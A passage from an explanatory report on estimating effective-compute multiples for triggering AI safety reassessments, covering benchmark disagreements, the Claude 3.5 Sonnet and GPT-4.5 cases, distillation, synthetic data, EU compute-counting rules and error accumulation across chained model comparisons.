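Equal limits aren't always fair either, because models use the same budget differently. On a test of diagnosing real engineering problems from Anthropic's past, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have stopped its investigations earlier under the same token budget. For its index, Anthropic enters each of a model's settings as a separate model and uses the highest-scoring one.

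Comparing each model at its best is a sensible convention for a safety rule, because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the settings that work. The comparison requires equal effort on both models. A laboratory can run each model at several token limits and plot the scores. If the new model's score is still rising at the highest limit, the estimated multiple K is probably too low.

The estimate also depends on which tools the baseline uses. Suppose that in the running example both models use today's scaffold, and the successor leads by 0.22, for a K of 3.7. The laboratory assessed the baseline a year ago with a cruder scaffold that left its ability 0.12 lower. Measured from there, the successor's lead is 0.34, and K is 7.6. The first K measures how much the model has changed, while the second measures how far capabilities have moved since they were last tested for danger. Part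 of that movement comes from the better scaffold, which also makes the baseline more capable, so the baseline may need a new assessment too.

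## When different measures give different multiples

A laboratory that calculates K from general text, from code and from a benchmark of long tasks can get three different answers for the same two models. A new recipe often improves some abilities much more than others, particularly if it has new training data or more reinforcement learning. For example, a recipe with better code data may be equivalent to twice the compute on ordinary prose and eight times on programming. People also infer a high multiple from a large jump in a benchmark score, often mistakenly.

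### Long tasks magnify small gains

Suppose a model completes a task only if it gets every step right, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability r. The chance of completing n steps is then r^n.

| Steps in the task | Success at 90% per step | Success at 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% |

The same improvement adds 5 points on a one-step test, adds 25 points on a ten-step test, and makes success on a thirty-step task five times as likely.

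K is the same in every row. Suppose the old recipe would need 3.7 times the baseline's compute to raise per-step success from 90% to 95%. The old-recipe model trained with that much compute would also complete 60% of the ten-step tasks and 21% of the thirty-step ones, so looking up any of these scores on the old recipe's curve gives a K of 3.7. In the running example, the same K corresponds to a fall in held-out loss from 1.899 to 1.875, or about 1.3%, so a small change in loss can correspond to a large change in task success.

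In real tasks, steps differ in difficulty and a model can notice and fix its mistakes. If the new recipe makes a model much better at recovering from mistakes, the recipe's multiple will be higher on long tasks than on single steps.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known dispute about this began in June 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the new model solved 64% of the problems on an internal test of agentic coding, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best. For each problem, the model received an open-source codebase and a request for a bug fix or new feature. It usually had to edit three or four files and could run its code and correct its mistakes, but it succeeded only if the result passed tests it couldn't see. Yet Anthropic stated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold" for a full assessment.

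One online critic thought this showed that the threshold was too high. The score had risen by a factor of 1.7 on a realistic test of a skill that matters for autonomous AI, yet the rule didn't require a full assessment. The critic also asked whether Anthropic had predicted the score in advance, and suggested that the company commit to revisiting the threshold if a model beat its predicted score on a dangerous-capability test by 10% or more.

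One possible defence for Anthropic is that a small improvement in each step of a long task can greatly raise the overall score. If a typical problem took ten steps, scores of 38% and 64% would correspond to success rates of 90.8% and 95.6% per step, and an Opus model trained with less than four times the compute might have improved as much. Anthropic would then be right that the trigger had not been met, and the critic's complaint would be that fourfold is too large a gap between assessments.

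Another defence is that much of the gain came after pretraining. Anthropic described the improvement in risk-related areas as consistent with "the incremental training and elicitation techniques" it had applied. Version 2.2 of its policy would have excluded such gains from K, but version 1.0 was still in force in June 2024, and its definition covered improvements in fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The defence is therefore weaker under the policy that applied at the time.

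Anthropic still ran safety tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking and autonomy, and the model stayed below the levels that Anthropic had set in advance as grounds for concern. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version before release, and METR briefly explored the model's autonomous abilities. These tests resolve the worry about that release, but the rule hadn't required any of them. The autonomy tests resembled the coding test on which the score had jumped, so it's hard to argue that the jump was in an irrelevant area.

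Anthropic didn't publish its estimate of K or the measure behind it. The published scores do allow a rough comparison between measures, using the gap between two older models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, as a ruler. On the S-shaped curve that capability indexes use, the log-odds of success, ln(score / (1 − score)), rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. If Opus had R times the effective compute of Claude 3 Sonnet, each benchmark gives

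K = R^(rise in log-odds from Opus to the new model / rise from Claude 3 Sonnet to Opus).

Anthropic hasn't disclosed R. The last column assumes that it was 4.

| Benchmark | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | K over Opus if R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 78.3% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 1.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 43.1% | 60.1% | 71.1% | 2.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 73.0% | 84.9% | 92.0% | 3.9 |
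| Internal agentic coding | 21% | 38% | 64% | 5.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 82.9% | 86.8% | 93.1% | 26 |

The order of the rows doesn't depend on R, but the values do. The agentic coding result gives a K of 4.1 if R was 3, and 19 if R was 10. MMLU gives less than 4 unless R was above 100. Each row uses scores from only two older models and assumes that those models shared a recipe, so none of the figures is a good estimate on its own. The estimate of 26 is especially doubtful because the two older models scored within four points of each other. Even so, the spread suggests that Anthropic could have been right about a general measure while the multiple on agentic coding was above 4.

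### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is nearly the reverse case, with a very large increase in pretraining but only modest results on tests of dangerous capabilities. In the first version of its system card, published on 27 February, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as its largest language model, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x", but "not a frontier model". OpenAI said it introduced no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with the company's earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 scored below two of those models, o1 and o3-mini, and below the research agent deep research on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities.

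"Computational efficiency" could have meant several things. Taken literally, it means the recipe multiplier, in which case GPT-4.5's recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute that GPT-4's would have needed for the same performance. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* estimates, with wide error bars and no inside information, that the model also took about ten times GPT-4's training compute, from five times the parameters and twice the data. Multiplying the two figures would put K above 100.

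OpenAI may instead have meant the total gain in effective compute. When Big Technology asked why the model wasn't called GPT-5, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that the company could predict the gains from an order of magnitude more training compute together with efficiency improvements, and that this model matched what it expected of a "4.5". If so, K is above 10, and the card used "efficiency" loosely for compute and recipe combined. OpenAI is unlikely to have meant the cost of running the model, since GPT-4.5 launched at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the launch price of GPT-4.

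The capability index of Ho and colleagues fits the second reading better. With their average slope, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 corresponds to a K of about 18, and with the slopes of the three Llama families, K ranges from 12 to 59. This is only a rough check, because the scores include gains from fine-tuning and the slopes come from another company's models. If GPT-4 is the baseline, GPT-4.5 is far above a fourfold trigger on every reading.

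OpenAI soon revised the card, and Interconnects reports that the version linked from the launch announcement no longer had the line saying GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. The short summary on the web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* contains neither that line nor the tenfold figure. OpenAI doesn't explain there what the figure measured.

Whether GPT-4.5's multiple over o1 is above or below 1 depends on the test. On PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly, against 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o. A multiple based on this test would be above 1. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and the model's results on autonomy and AI research tasks were between those of GPT-4o and o1. A multiple based on those tasks would be below 1.

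OpenAI ran its full set of tests on GPT-4.5 and found no significant increase in risk over existing models. A rule based on pretraining loss would have required the same assessment, which in hindsight looks like a false alarm. But a stronger pretrained model can be a better starting point for later training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* predicted that pretraining and reasoning would complement each other, so a high multiple on pretraining loss can be an early warning of what a later version might do.

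The opposite error became more likely with the next generation. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the ratio of their training compute is below 1. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training, the stages after pretraining. But GPT-5 has a K of about 28 over GPT-4.5 on the capability index. A laboratory that measured only the pretrained models could have missed most of that gain.

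### When two losses give the same multiple

Researchers have studied how well the loss on one kind of text predicts the loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets, some made up entirely of code and others with almost none. For models trained on one dataset, they found that the losses on two texts, x and y, follow a shifted power law:

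L_y − E_y = a × (L_x − E_x)^κ.

E_x and E_y are the loss floors that models trained on that dataset approach on each text, and a and κ are fitted constants. The fits remained accurate for larger models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting.

Recipes that share this formula give the same K on both texts. The successor's advantage on y is its advantage on x raised to the power κ, but the old recipe's scaling exponent on y is also κ times its exponent on x, so κ cancels when we calculate K.

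They cancel only if the laboratory uses the right exponent for each text. If κ is 1.5 and the laboratory inverts the code loss with the exponent from general text, it gets 3.7^1.5, or about 7, instead of 3.7. Even a small difference between exponents can matter near a trigger. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared models trained and tested on different datasets, the ratio of the scaling exponents ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. Borrowing an exponent from another dataset could therefore change a K of 3.7 to between 3.2 and 4.4.

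The curves relating loss on one text to loss on another were mostly close to straight lines, but for models trained on data with little code, each further improvement on English text brought a smaller improvement on code. On multiple-choice tasks, by contrast, the loss on the correct answer often fell faster as training loss got lower. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such tasks resemble rare parts of the training data, which only larger or longer-trained models learn well.

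They also found that models trained on one dataset approach a higher loss floor on a second dataset than models trained directly on the second. If the baseline's data contained almost no code and the successor's contains a lot, the old recipe's code loss may therefore level off above the successor's. In that case, the laboratory can report only that K on code is above the trigger.

### Training data changes the relation

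Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to find which parts of a recipe change the relation between losses. They changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset, the Pile, shifted it slightly.

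Other changes mattered much less. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, barely moved the curve, and changing the tokenizer usually had a minor effect. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect. The models trained for the study had about 420 million parameters by default, so the evidence for full-size models is mostly indirect.

A laboratory can quickly check whether code needs its own multiple by plotting code loss against general loss for every model in its old and new ladders. If all the points lie on one curve, the two texts should give the same K, and the general text is enough. If the new ladder lies below the old one, the new recipe is better at code than the old one at the same general loss, and code needs its own multiple. A change of architecture alone should leave the points on one curve, while a change of data will probably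 produce two.

In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues extend this idea from losses to abilities. They assume that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but only if the models were trained on the same data. They limit their method to improvements in the model itself and expect research on data to need different techniques. The successor in the running example has a new data mixture, so its laboratory can't take the assumption for granted.

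### From loss to task scores

Loss predicts other losses more reliably than it predicts task scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On each of the other 28, scores either got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

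Such a task can make K meaningless. If the old recipe's scores rise and then fall, two different amounts of compute match the same score, and if there is no trend, any amount might match it. Some of this irregularity comes from the experiment rather than the task. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models tested had similar losses, but it did show one in another study with a wider range of losses. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study and improved smoothly in the other. A laboratory should therefore check each benchmark on its own ladder of old-recipe models before using it to estimate K.

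The 2025 study also shows that the choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison. It compared models trained on two web-based datasets, C4 and RedPajama. Both sets of models had the same HellaSwag scores at the same loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed much better when compared at the same loss on programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same switch reversed which dataset looked better. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, which lowers a model's loss on programming languages without helping it in conversation.

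These findings are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found smooth curves when they measured the loss on correct answers. On one difficult science test, a Mamba model's loss improved smoothly even though the model never did better than chance. This is another reason to measure the loss on expert answers when small models always fail a dangerous task.

### Choosing between the measures

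A laboratory that finds several multiples needs a rule for choosing which one to compare with the trigger, because the choice can decide the outcome. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures, again with R at 4, are an example.

| Rule | K | Full assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| General measure (MMLU) | 1.5 | No |
| Geometric mean of the first four tests | 3.1 | No |
| Geometric mean of all five tests | 4.7 | Yes |
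| Agentic coding alone | 5.9 | Yes |
| Highest of all five tests | 26 | Yes |

Held-out loss on broad text is a practical general measure because it has little noise, follows a smooth curve and is available during training. This makes it a sensible basis for scheduling an assessment. But when the data or the later training stages have changed, it can fail to show a large gain in the one ability that matters.

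Averaging over relevant domains, with whatever weights the laboratory chooses, reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. If K is 2 in four of five equally weighted domains and 20 in the fifth, the geometric mean is 3.2. That is below the trigger, even though the dangerous ability in the fifth domain has advanced as much as it would from a twentyfold increase in compute.

Taking the highest multiple in any risk-relevant domain catches this case, but it also tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. Suppose the true K is 3 in all five domains, and each estimate has an independent error that is typically a factor of 1.35. A single estimate would exceed 4 about 17% of the time, while the highest of the five would do so about 60% of the time. Adding more tests would make false alarms even more likely. Under this rule, the doubtful BIG-Bench Hard figure of 26 would determine the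 overall multiple by itself.

The best compromise is to average several tests within each domain and then compare the highest domain result with the trigger. The domains should be ones where AI could cause serious harm, such as hacking, biology or automated AI research. BIG-Bench Hard would then drop out, and agentic coding would count as one of several tests of autonomy. Some false alarms would remain, but spending staff time on them is better than missing a jump, which can leave a dangerous ability untested. The margin for error around the trigger of 4 is a separate question.

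Anthropic's published rule left this choice open. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* restated it in August 2025 as an increase of fourfold or more "on automated tests in risk-relevant domains". That wording could mean an average over the domains or a result in any one of them. In the accompanying policy, Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix to track pretraining, which suggests an average.

The critic's proposal about predictions is a useful safeguard under any of these rules. Before testing the finished successor, the laboratory uses its main estimate of K to predict the score on each dangerous-capability test. If Anthropic had relied on MMLU's K of 1.5, the same curves would have predicted 44% on agentic coding. The actual score was 64%, and a gap of 20 points is enough to show that the general measure did not capture some of the improvement. Even with a K of 4, the predicted score would have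 been only 59%.

Sometimes a laboratory can avoid calculating a multiple. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. If the tests cover the relevant abilities, this amounts to showing that the highest K over Mythos 5 is below 1, with no need for scaling curves or weights. The method works only if the stronger model has been thoroughly assessed and the new one doesn't beat it on any relevant test. GPT-4.5 would have failed such a comparison with o1 if the tests had included factual knowledge.

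## Distilled models and models trained on synthetic data

Many developers now train models partly on the output of other models. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher, usually a larger model, assigns to each possible next token. Developers can also have a model write or rephrase text, called synthetic data, and train another model on it. In both cases, some of the new model's ability comes from computation that went into a different model, so its own training compute can be a poor guide to what it can do.

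*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If only its own training FLOP were counted, DistilBERT would have a multiple of 0.03 over its teacher, even though it performed nearly as well.

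Large developers also use larger models to train smaller ones. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth, which makes it harder to interpret the company's statement that the Muse Spark recipe matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If Meta counted only Maverick's own training run, the stated gain is conservative because it leaves out the compute used to train Behemoth. If the figure for Maverick includes some of Behemoth's training, part of the gain may come from no longer spending compute on a teacher model.

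### Four ways to count one student

Suppose a second laboratory uses the old recipe from the running example, and its last fully assessed model took 10^24 FLOP to train. It now trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 4.17 trillion tokens, which also takes 10^24 FLOP. It licenses the running example's 10^25 FLOP model, which has 200 billion parameters, to use as the teacher.

The teacher calculates its probabilities for every token, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. This adds 2 × 200 billion × 4.17 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the student's own training. The finished student has a held-out loss of 1.9133, which corresponds to 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the old recipe's curve.

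| What the laboratory counts | FLOP | K | Full assessment at a fourfold trigger? | K if the teacher is the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 | No | 0.1 |
| Student's training and teacher's outputs | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 | No | 0.3 |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.27 × 10^25 | 12.7 | Yes | 1.3 |
| Old recipe's compute for equal loss | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 | Yes | 0.5 |

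Only the last row follows the definition of K. The other three add up operations as if each had the same effect as an operation of ordinary training.

Counting only the student's training compute misses the teacher's contribution. Adding the compute the teacher uses to generate outputs makes the result depend on how the student's training compute is split between parameters and tokens. A student with 20 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens takes the same 10^24 FLOP to train, but the teacher must process twice as many tokens. The multiple then rises from 2.7 to 4.3, which is above the trigger, even if this student is no better.

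Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's gives every student a high multiple, even a weak one. A tiny student trained with 10^22 FLOP would have a K above 10. The laboratory could instead divide the teacher's training compute among all the students that learn from it. With ten students, each one's share is 10^24 FLOP, and K in the example falls from 12.7 to 3.7. The decision would then depend on how many other students the laboratory trained.

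The last column covers the more common case in which a laboratory distils its own fully assessed model. All four figures are below 4, so the choice of count doesn't affect whether the student reaches a fourfold trigger. It would matter for a stricter limit, such as the K of 1 that Anthropic once set for models trained before better security was ready. The student exceeds that limit only if the laboratory counts the teacher's training compute.

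Giving the distilled recipe a multiplier of 5 would not rescue the simple product, because that multiplier applies only to this student and this teacher. A student learning from a fixed teacher mostly approaches the teacher's loss, here 1.899, which the old recipe reaches with 10^25 FLOP. With the same teacher, a student trained with 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a multiplier of about 1 at most. The gain might persist if the larger student had a better teacher. The scaling curve for a ladder of students depends on whether the teacher stays fixed or grows with them, so there is no single curve from which to read m.

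### How the teacher affects the student's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured these effects, mostly at Apple. Their students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, and each teacher had trained on a different part of the dataset from its students. The team fitted this formula to the students' losses:

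L_S = L_T + Q × (A / P^α + B / D^β)^γ, with

Q = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L₀))^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

L_S is the student's loss on real text and L_T is the teacher's. P and D are the student's parameter count and number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are fitted constants.

The bracket in the first line shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. (In some experiments, a student reached a lower loss than its teacher.) Q reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term of the formula but raises the second. Beyond some point the second effect is larger, and improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.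 According to Busbridge and colleagues, it depends on how well the two models can learn, and a difference in size is only one possible cause.

The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. This is a strong argument against adding the teacher's FLOP to the student's. Suppose the teacher is replaced with one of the same size and loss, trained by a recipe 1.86 times as efficient. By the formula, the student is unchanged, but the compute count that includes the teacher's training falls from 12.7 to 8.0 times the baseline.

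Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only when two conditions were met. First, the student's compute or token count had to be below a threshold, which was higher for larger students. Above that threshold, ordinary training did as well or better, even when the teacher's compute was not counted. Second, the teacher had to exist already or have another use, such as serving customers or teaching several students. When the compute total included training a new teacher for a single student, ordinary training with the same total always gave a lower loss.

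These findings put rough limits on K. In the invented case, spending all 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP on ordinary training should have produced a better model than the student, so K should be below 12.7. If the student is also below the threshold at which distillation stops helping, K should be above about 1. This range is far too wide to determine whether the model meets a fourfold trigger, but it shows that one of the two simplest counts is too low and the other too high.

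Predicting the student's loss from the formula doesn't narrow the range much. The formula was accurate to within about 1% of the loss, including when the team extrapolated from weaker to stronger models. For a student with a loss of 1.9133, a 1% error either way would put K anywhere from 2.1 to 12.8. The invented student is also larger than any model in the experiments and trains on about eight times as much data. The formula is useful for choosing a teacher and planning a budget, but the laboratory has to measure the finished student to estimate K.

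The best way to divide a compute budget also changed with scale. For students of up to about 3 billion parameters, most of the compute should go into training the teacher when the total is 10^21 FLOP or less. When the total is 10^25 FLOP or more, most of it should be split equally between training the student and generating the teacher's outputs. For students above about 10 billion parameters, a budget that large should be split equally among training the student, generating the teacher's outputs and training the teacher. A fixed rule for converting teacher compute into student compute, such as counting a tenth of it, would therefore be accurate only at some scales.

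### Training on generated text

Synthetic text fits the ordinary method better than distillation does because it is a dataset like any other. The laboratory can train a new ladder on the text, compare it with the old ladder and treat the difference as a data gain. The estimate then excludes the generator's compute. The method assumes that the gain stays the same as models grow, but there is some evidence that the gain from synthetic text changes with model size.

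*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) compares students of 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 200 million tokens of real web text with and without added text from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The added text was produced in three ways, and each lowered the larger student's loss by at least 0.06 more than the smaller student's.

On the running example's old curve at 10^19 FLOP, a further gain of 0.06 is equivalent to about 2.2 times the compute. A laboratory that measured the gain on a small student and assumed it was constant could underestimate the speed-up for a student five times as large by a factor of about 2. The conversion is approximate because the experiment was limited by data rather than compute. The larger student had about one token of real text for every seven parameters, whereas a compute-optimal model has about 20 tokens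 per parameter. Without synthetic text, longer training would have meant repeating the same small collection. A laboratory with trillions of tokens of real text would probably gain less from synthetic text.

The study also found that rephrasing helped only once models were large enough, and that more capable generators eventually stopped improving the results. The second finding resembles the capacity gap in distillation. If a generator with ten times the training compute produces no better training text, counting that compute would raise the student's multiple about tenfold even though the student is no better.

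These experiments measured loss and, for a small collection of 1.3 million tokens, question-answering accuracy. They don't establish whether the same speed-up applies to programming, hacking or laboratory biology. An AI lab would have to score its own ladders on those subjects to find out.

When training on synthetic text starts from an existing model, that head start can also make a gain look large in small experiments and disappear in large ones. If the starting model is worth 10^21 FLOP, it doubles the effective compute of a run of that size but adds only 0.1% to a run of 10^24 FLOP. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) discusses a formula from research on fine-tuning that includes an extra term for the data the model has, in effect, already learned from.

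Generating training text usually takes a small part of the total compute. Epoch AI puts it at about 25% of pretraining compute for Microsoft's phi-4, which learned partly from text by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Including it would raise phi-4's compute by a factor of 1.25. This factor counts only the compute used to generate the text, and phi-4 could have gained much more or much less than that from GPT-4o.

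### Strong on the test, weaker elsewhere

Developers choose what a teacher model writes about, so a student model can become very good at a few subjects without improving much at others. School mathematics is a well-studied example. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reviews results on the GSM8K benchmark. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of its problems. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. Even models with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

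The smallest models therefore outscored an ordinary model ten times their size. If both were trained on similar amounts of text, the recipe multiplier on this one benchmark would be above 10. But Erben and colleagues note that small models seem to be less flexible than larger ones when reasoning across different fields, so a multiplier of 10 would be badly wrong for the models in general.

Averaging over many benchmarks doesn't solve this. Suppose a student has a K of 20 on the subject its teacher wrote about and 1.5 on everything else. If four of the laboratory's ten tests cover that subject, the geometric mean is 4.2, which is a false alarm if the subject is school mathematics. If only one test covers it, the mean is 1.9, which hides a dangerous specialty if the subject is virology.

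Held-out loss can understate the multiple. A student trained mostly on generated text may be worse at predicting ordinary writing, as chat models are, even if it is better at answering questions. A low multiple on loss therefore doesn't show that a high multiple on benchmarks is wrong. If the two differ widely and further tests don't explain why, the laboratory should treat K as unknown and follow its rule for uncertain estimates.

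When a laboratory trains a student model on text generated by a teacher model, it has information that it doesn't have for most models. It knows which prompts it gave the teacher, so it can list the subjects of the synthetic text and test the student on those in particular. It can also compare the student with the teacher. If the teacher has been fully assessed and the student does no better on any relevant test, much of the existing evidence carries over. The laboratory has to run this comparison because a student can overtake its teacher on a narrow skill. For example, if the teacher attempts each programming problem a hundred times and the laboratory keeps only programs that pass the tests, the student learns from the teacher's best work.

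A capability index can include distilled models because it calculates ability from scores alone. But distilled models distort the conversion of ability into compute, so Ho and colleagues excluded them from that step. They mention large amounts of synthetic data as another source of the same distortion.

A distilled model in the old family can also distort the slope. Suppose two old models differ tenfold in training compute, and the true slope is 0.168, the average that Ho and colleagues found. If the smaller one is a student that gained 0.10 in ability from its teacher, the slope appears to be only 0.125. The successor's lead of 0.22 in the running example then gives a K of 5.8 instead of 3.7. Small models are the likeliest to be students, so this error will usually make K too high. (Distillation probably doesn't explain the unusually low slope of the LLaMA 3.1 family. As far as Ho and colleagues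 know, its smaller models weren't distilled.)

Outsiders who estimate compute from performance face the reverse problem. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, describes how the group makes such estimates when a developer discloses too little. For each of many benchmarks, Epoch fits a curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the scores of the model whose compute is unknown. For the invented student, a perfect estimate of this kind would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the right number for K but five times the compute used to train the student.

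### How official rules count a teacher's compute

In choosing among these counts, regulators have mostly left out the teacher's training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The Act's introductory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts towards this total.

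The European Commission counts the compute that generated private synthetic data, including discarded samples. Developers may leave out the compute behind publicly available synthetic data, because that data can be impossible to tell apart from other public text. They may also leave out the compute used to train a parent model used in distillation.

Counting the compute spent on discarded samples can raise a total considerably. Suppose the hypothetical student learns from text instead of probabilities, and the teacher wrote a fifth of the student's 4.17 trillion training tokens. If the laboratory keeps everything the teacher writes, generation takes about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If it keeps one sample in ten, generation takes ten times as much compute and the total is 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Stricter selection may well produce a better student, but there is no reason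 to expect the student's effective compute to be 3.3 times as high.

Developers may not know how much text the generator discarded. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) raised this problem for developers who buy synthetic data or generate it with another company's model. The draft let them use reasonable estimates if they documented the method.

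Erben and colleagues proposed a somewhat different rule, which would count a teacher model's compute when it produces training signals for one particular student, as in distillation, but not when it produces text that anyone could reuse. They acknowledge that excluding reusable text fits poorly with the Act's mention of synthetic data. If the teacher doesn't change during the student's training, they would count only the compute used to generate its outputs, not the compute used to train it.

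The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data. The Forum is an industry body whose members include major AI developers. Its brief recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model and counting models separately if they have never trained together. By that reasoning, a teacher's training compute would not count towards its student's total, but the brief doesn't settle whether the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs would.

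| Rule | Teacher's training | Teacher's outputs | Total for the invented student (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, private outputs | Leave out | Count | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| European Commission, public outputs | Leave out | Leave out | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | Leave out | Count | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leave out, by analogy | Unclear | 1.0 or 2.7 × 10^24 |

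The table treats the teacher's probabilities as synthetic data, although this isn't explicit in the Commission's guidelines. EU law also uses more than one compute count. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, developers add up everything in the first row. For other models, they count only the compute that directly updates the parameters, which is 10^24 FLOP for this student.

All of these totals are below 10^25 FLOP, so the student would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, although the European Commission can still designate a model on other grounds. Developers need to know whether a legal threshold applies to them, preferably before training starts, and outsiders need to be able to check the figures it uses. Operations are suitable for this because developers can plan and record them. The Commission nonetheless calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality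 and capabilities.

Erben and colleagues explain that a fuller count would not solve the problem, because even if a developer disclosed everything about its teachers and synthetic data, nobody could reliably work out how much of a teacher's training compute had turned into better data for the student. A retesting rule doesn't need that figure, because it compares the finished student with a model the laboratory has already tested. If the second laboratory published its teacher's outputs, the student's legal total would fall from 2.7 × 10^24 to 10^24 FLOP, but its K would still be 5.

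## Chaining comparisons across model generations

Laboratories often compare a new model only with the one before it, because the two share most of their code and tests. To get the multiple over an older model, they can multiply the steps:

K = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ,

where each link k is one model's multiple over its immediate predecessor. Suppose the laboratory in the running example had reached its successor through five updates, each with a recorded multiple of 1.3. Then K is 1.3^5, or 3.7 again, just below the fourfold trigger. But this estimate contains five measurement errors instead of one.

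### How errors add up

Multiplying the links is equivalent to adding their logarithms. The natural logarithm of 1.3 is 0.262, so the logarithms of five such links add up to 1.312, and e^1.312 is 3.7. The errors in the logarithms also add. If each link is uncertain by a factor of 1.25 either way, the error in its logarithm is ln 1.25, or 0.223.

Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of links. For five links, the total is √5 × 0.223 = 0.499, a factor of about 1.65. If all five links have the same error, nothing cancels, and the total is 5 × 0.223 = 1.116, a factor of about 3.05.

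A consistent bias also accumulates with every link. If the laboratory records each link's multiple 15% too low, the logarithm of the chained multiple is too low by 0.163 per link, or 0.813 over five links. The true multiple is then e^0.813, or about 2.25, times the recorded one.

Real errors are usually somewhere between independent and fully shared. If any two links' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in ln K is

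0.223 × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

| Links | Independent errors | Errors with ρ = 0.5 | Fully shared errors | True K / recorded K if each link is 15% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.37 | 3.05 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 9.31 | 5.08 |

The recorded K of 3.7 has a range of 2.3 to 6.1 if the errors are independent and 1.2 to 11 if they are fully shared. With the steady 15% underestimate, the true K is 8.4, more than twice the trigger.

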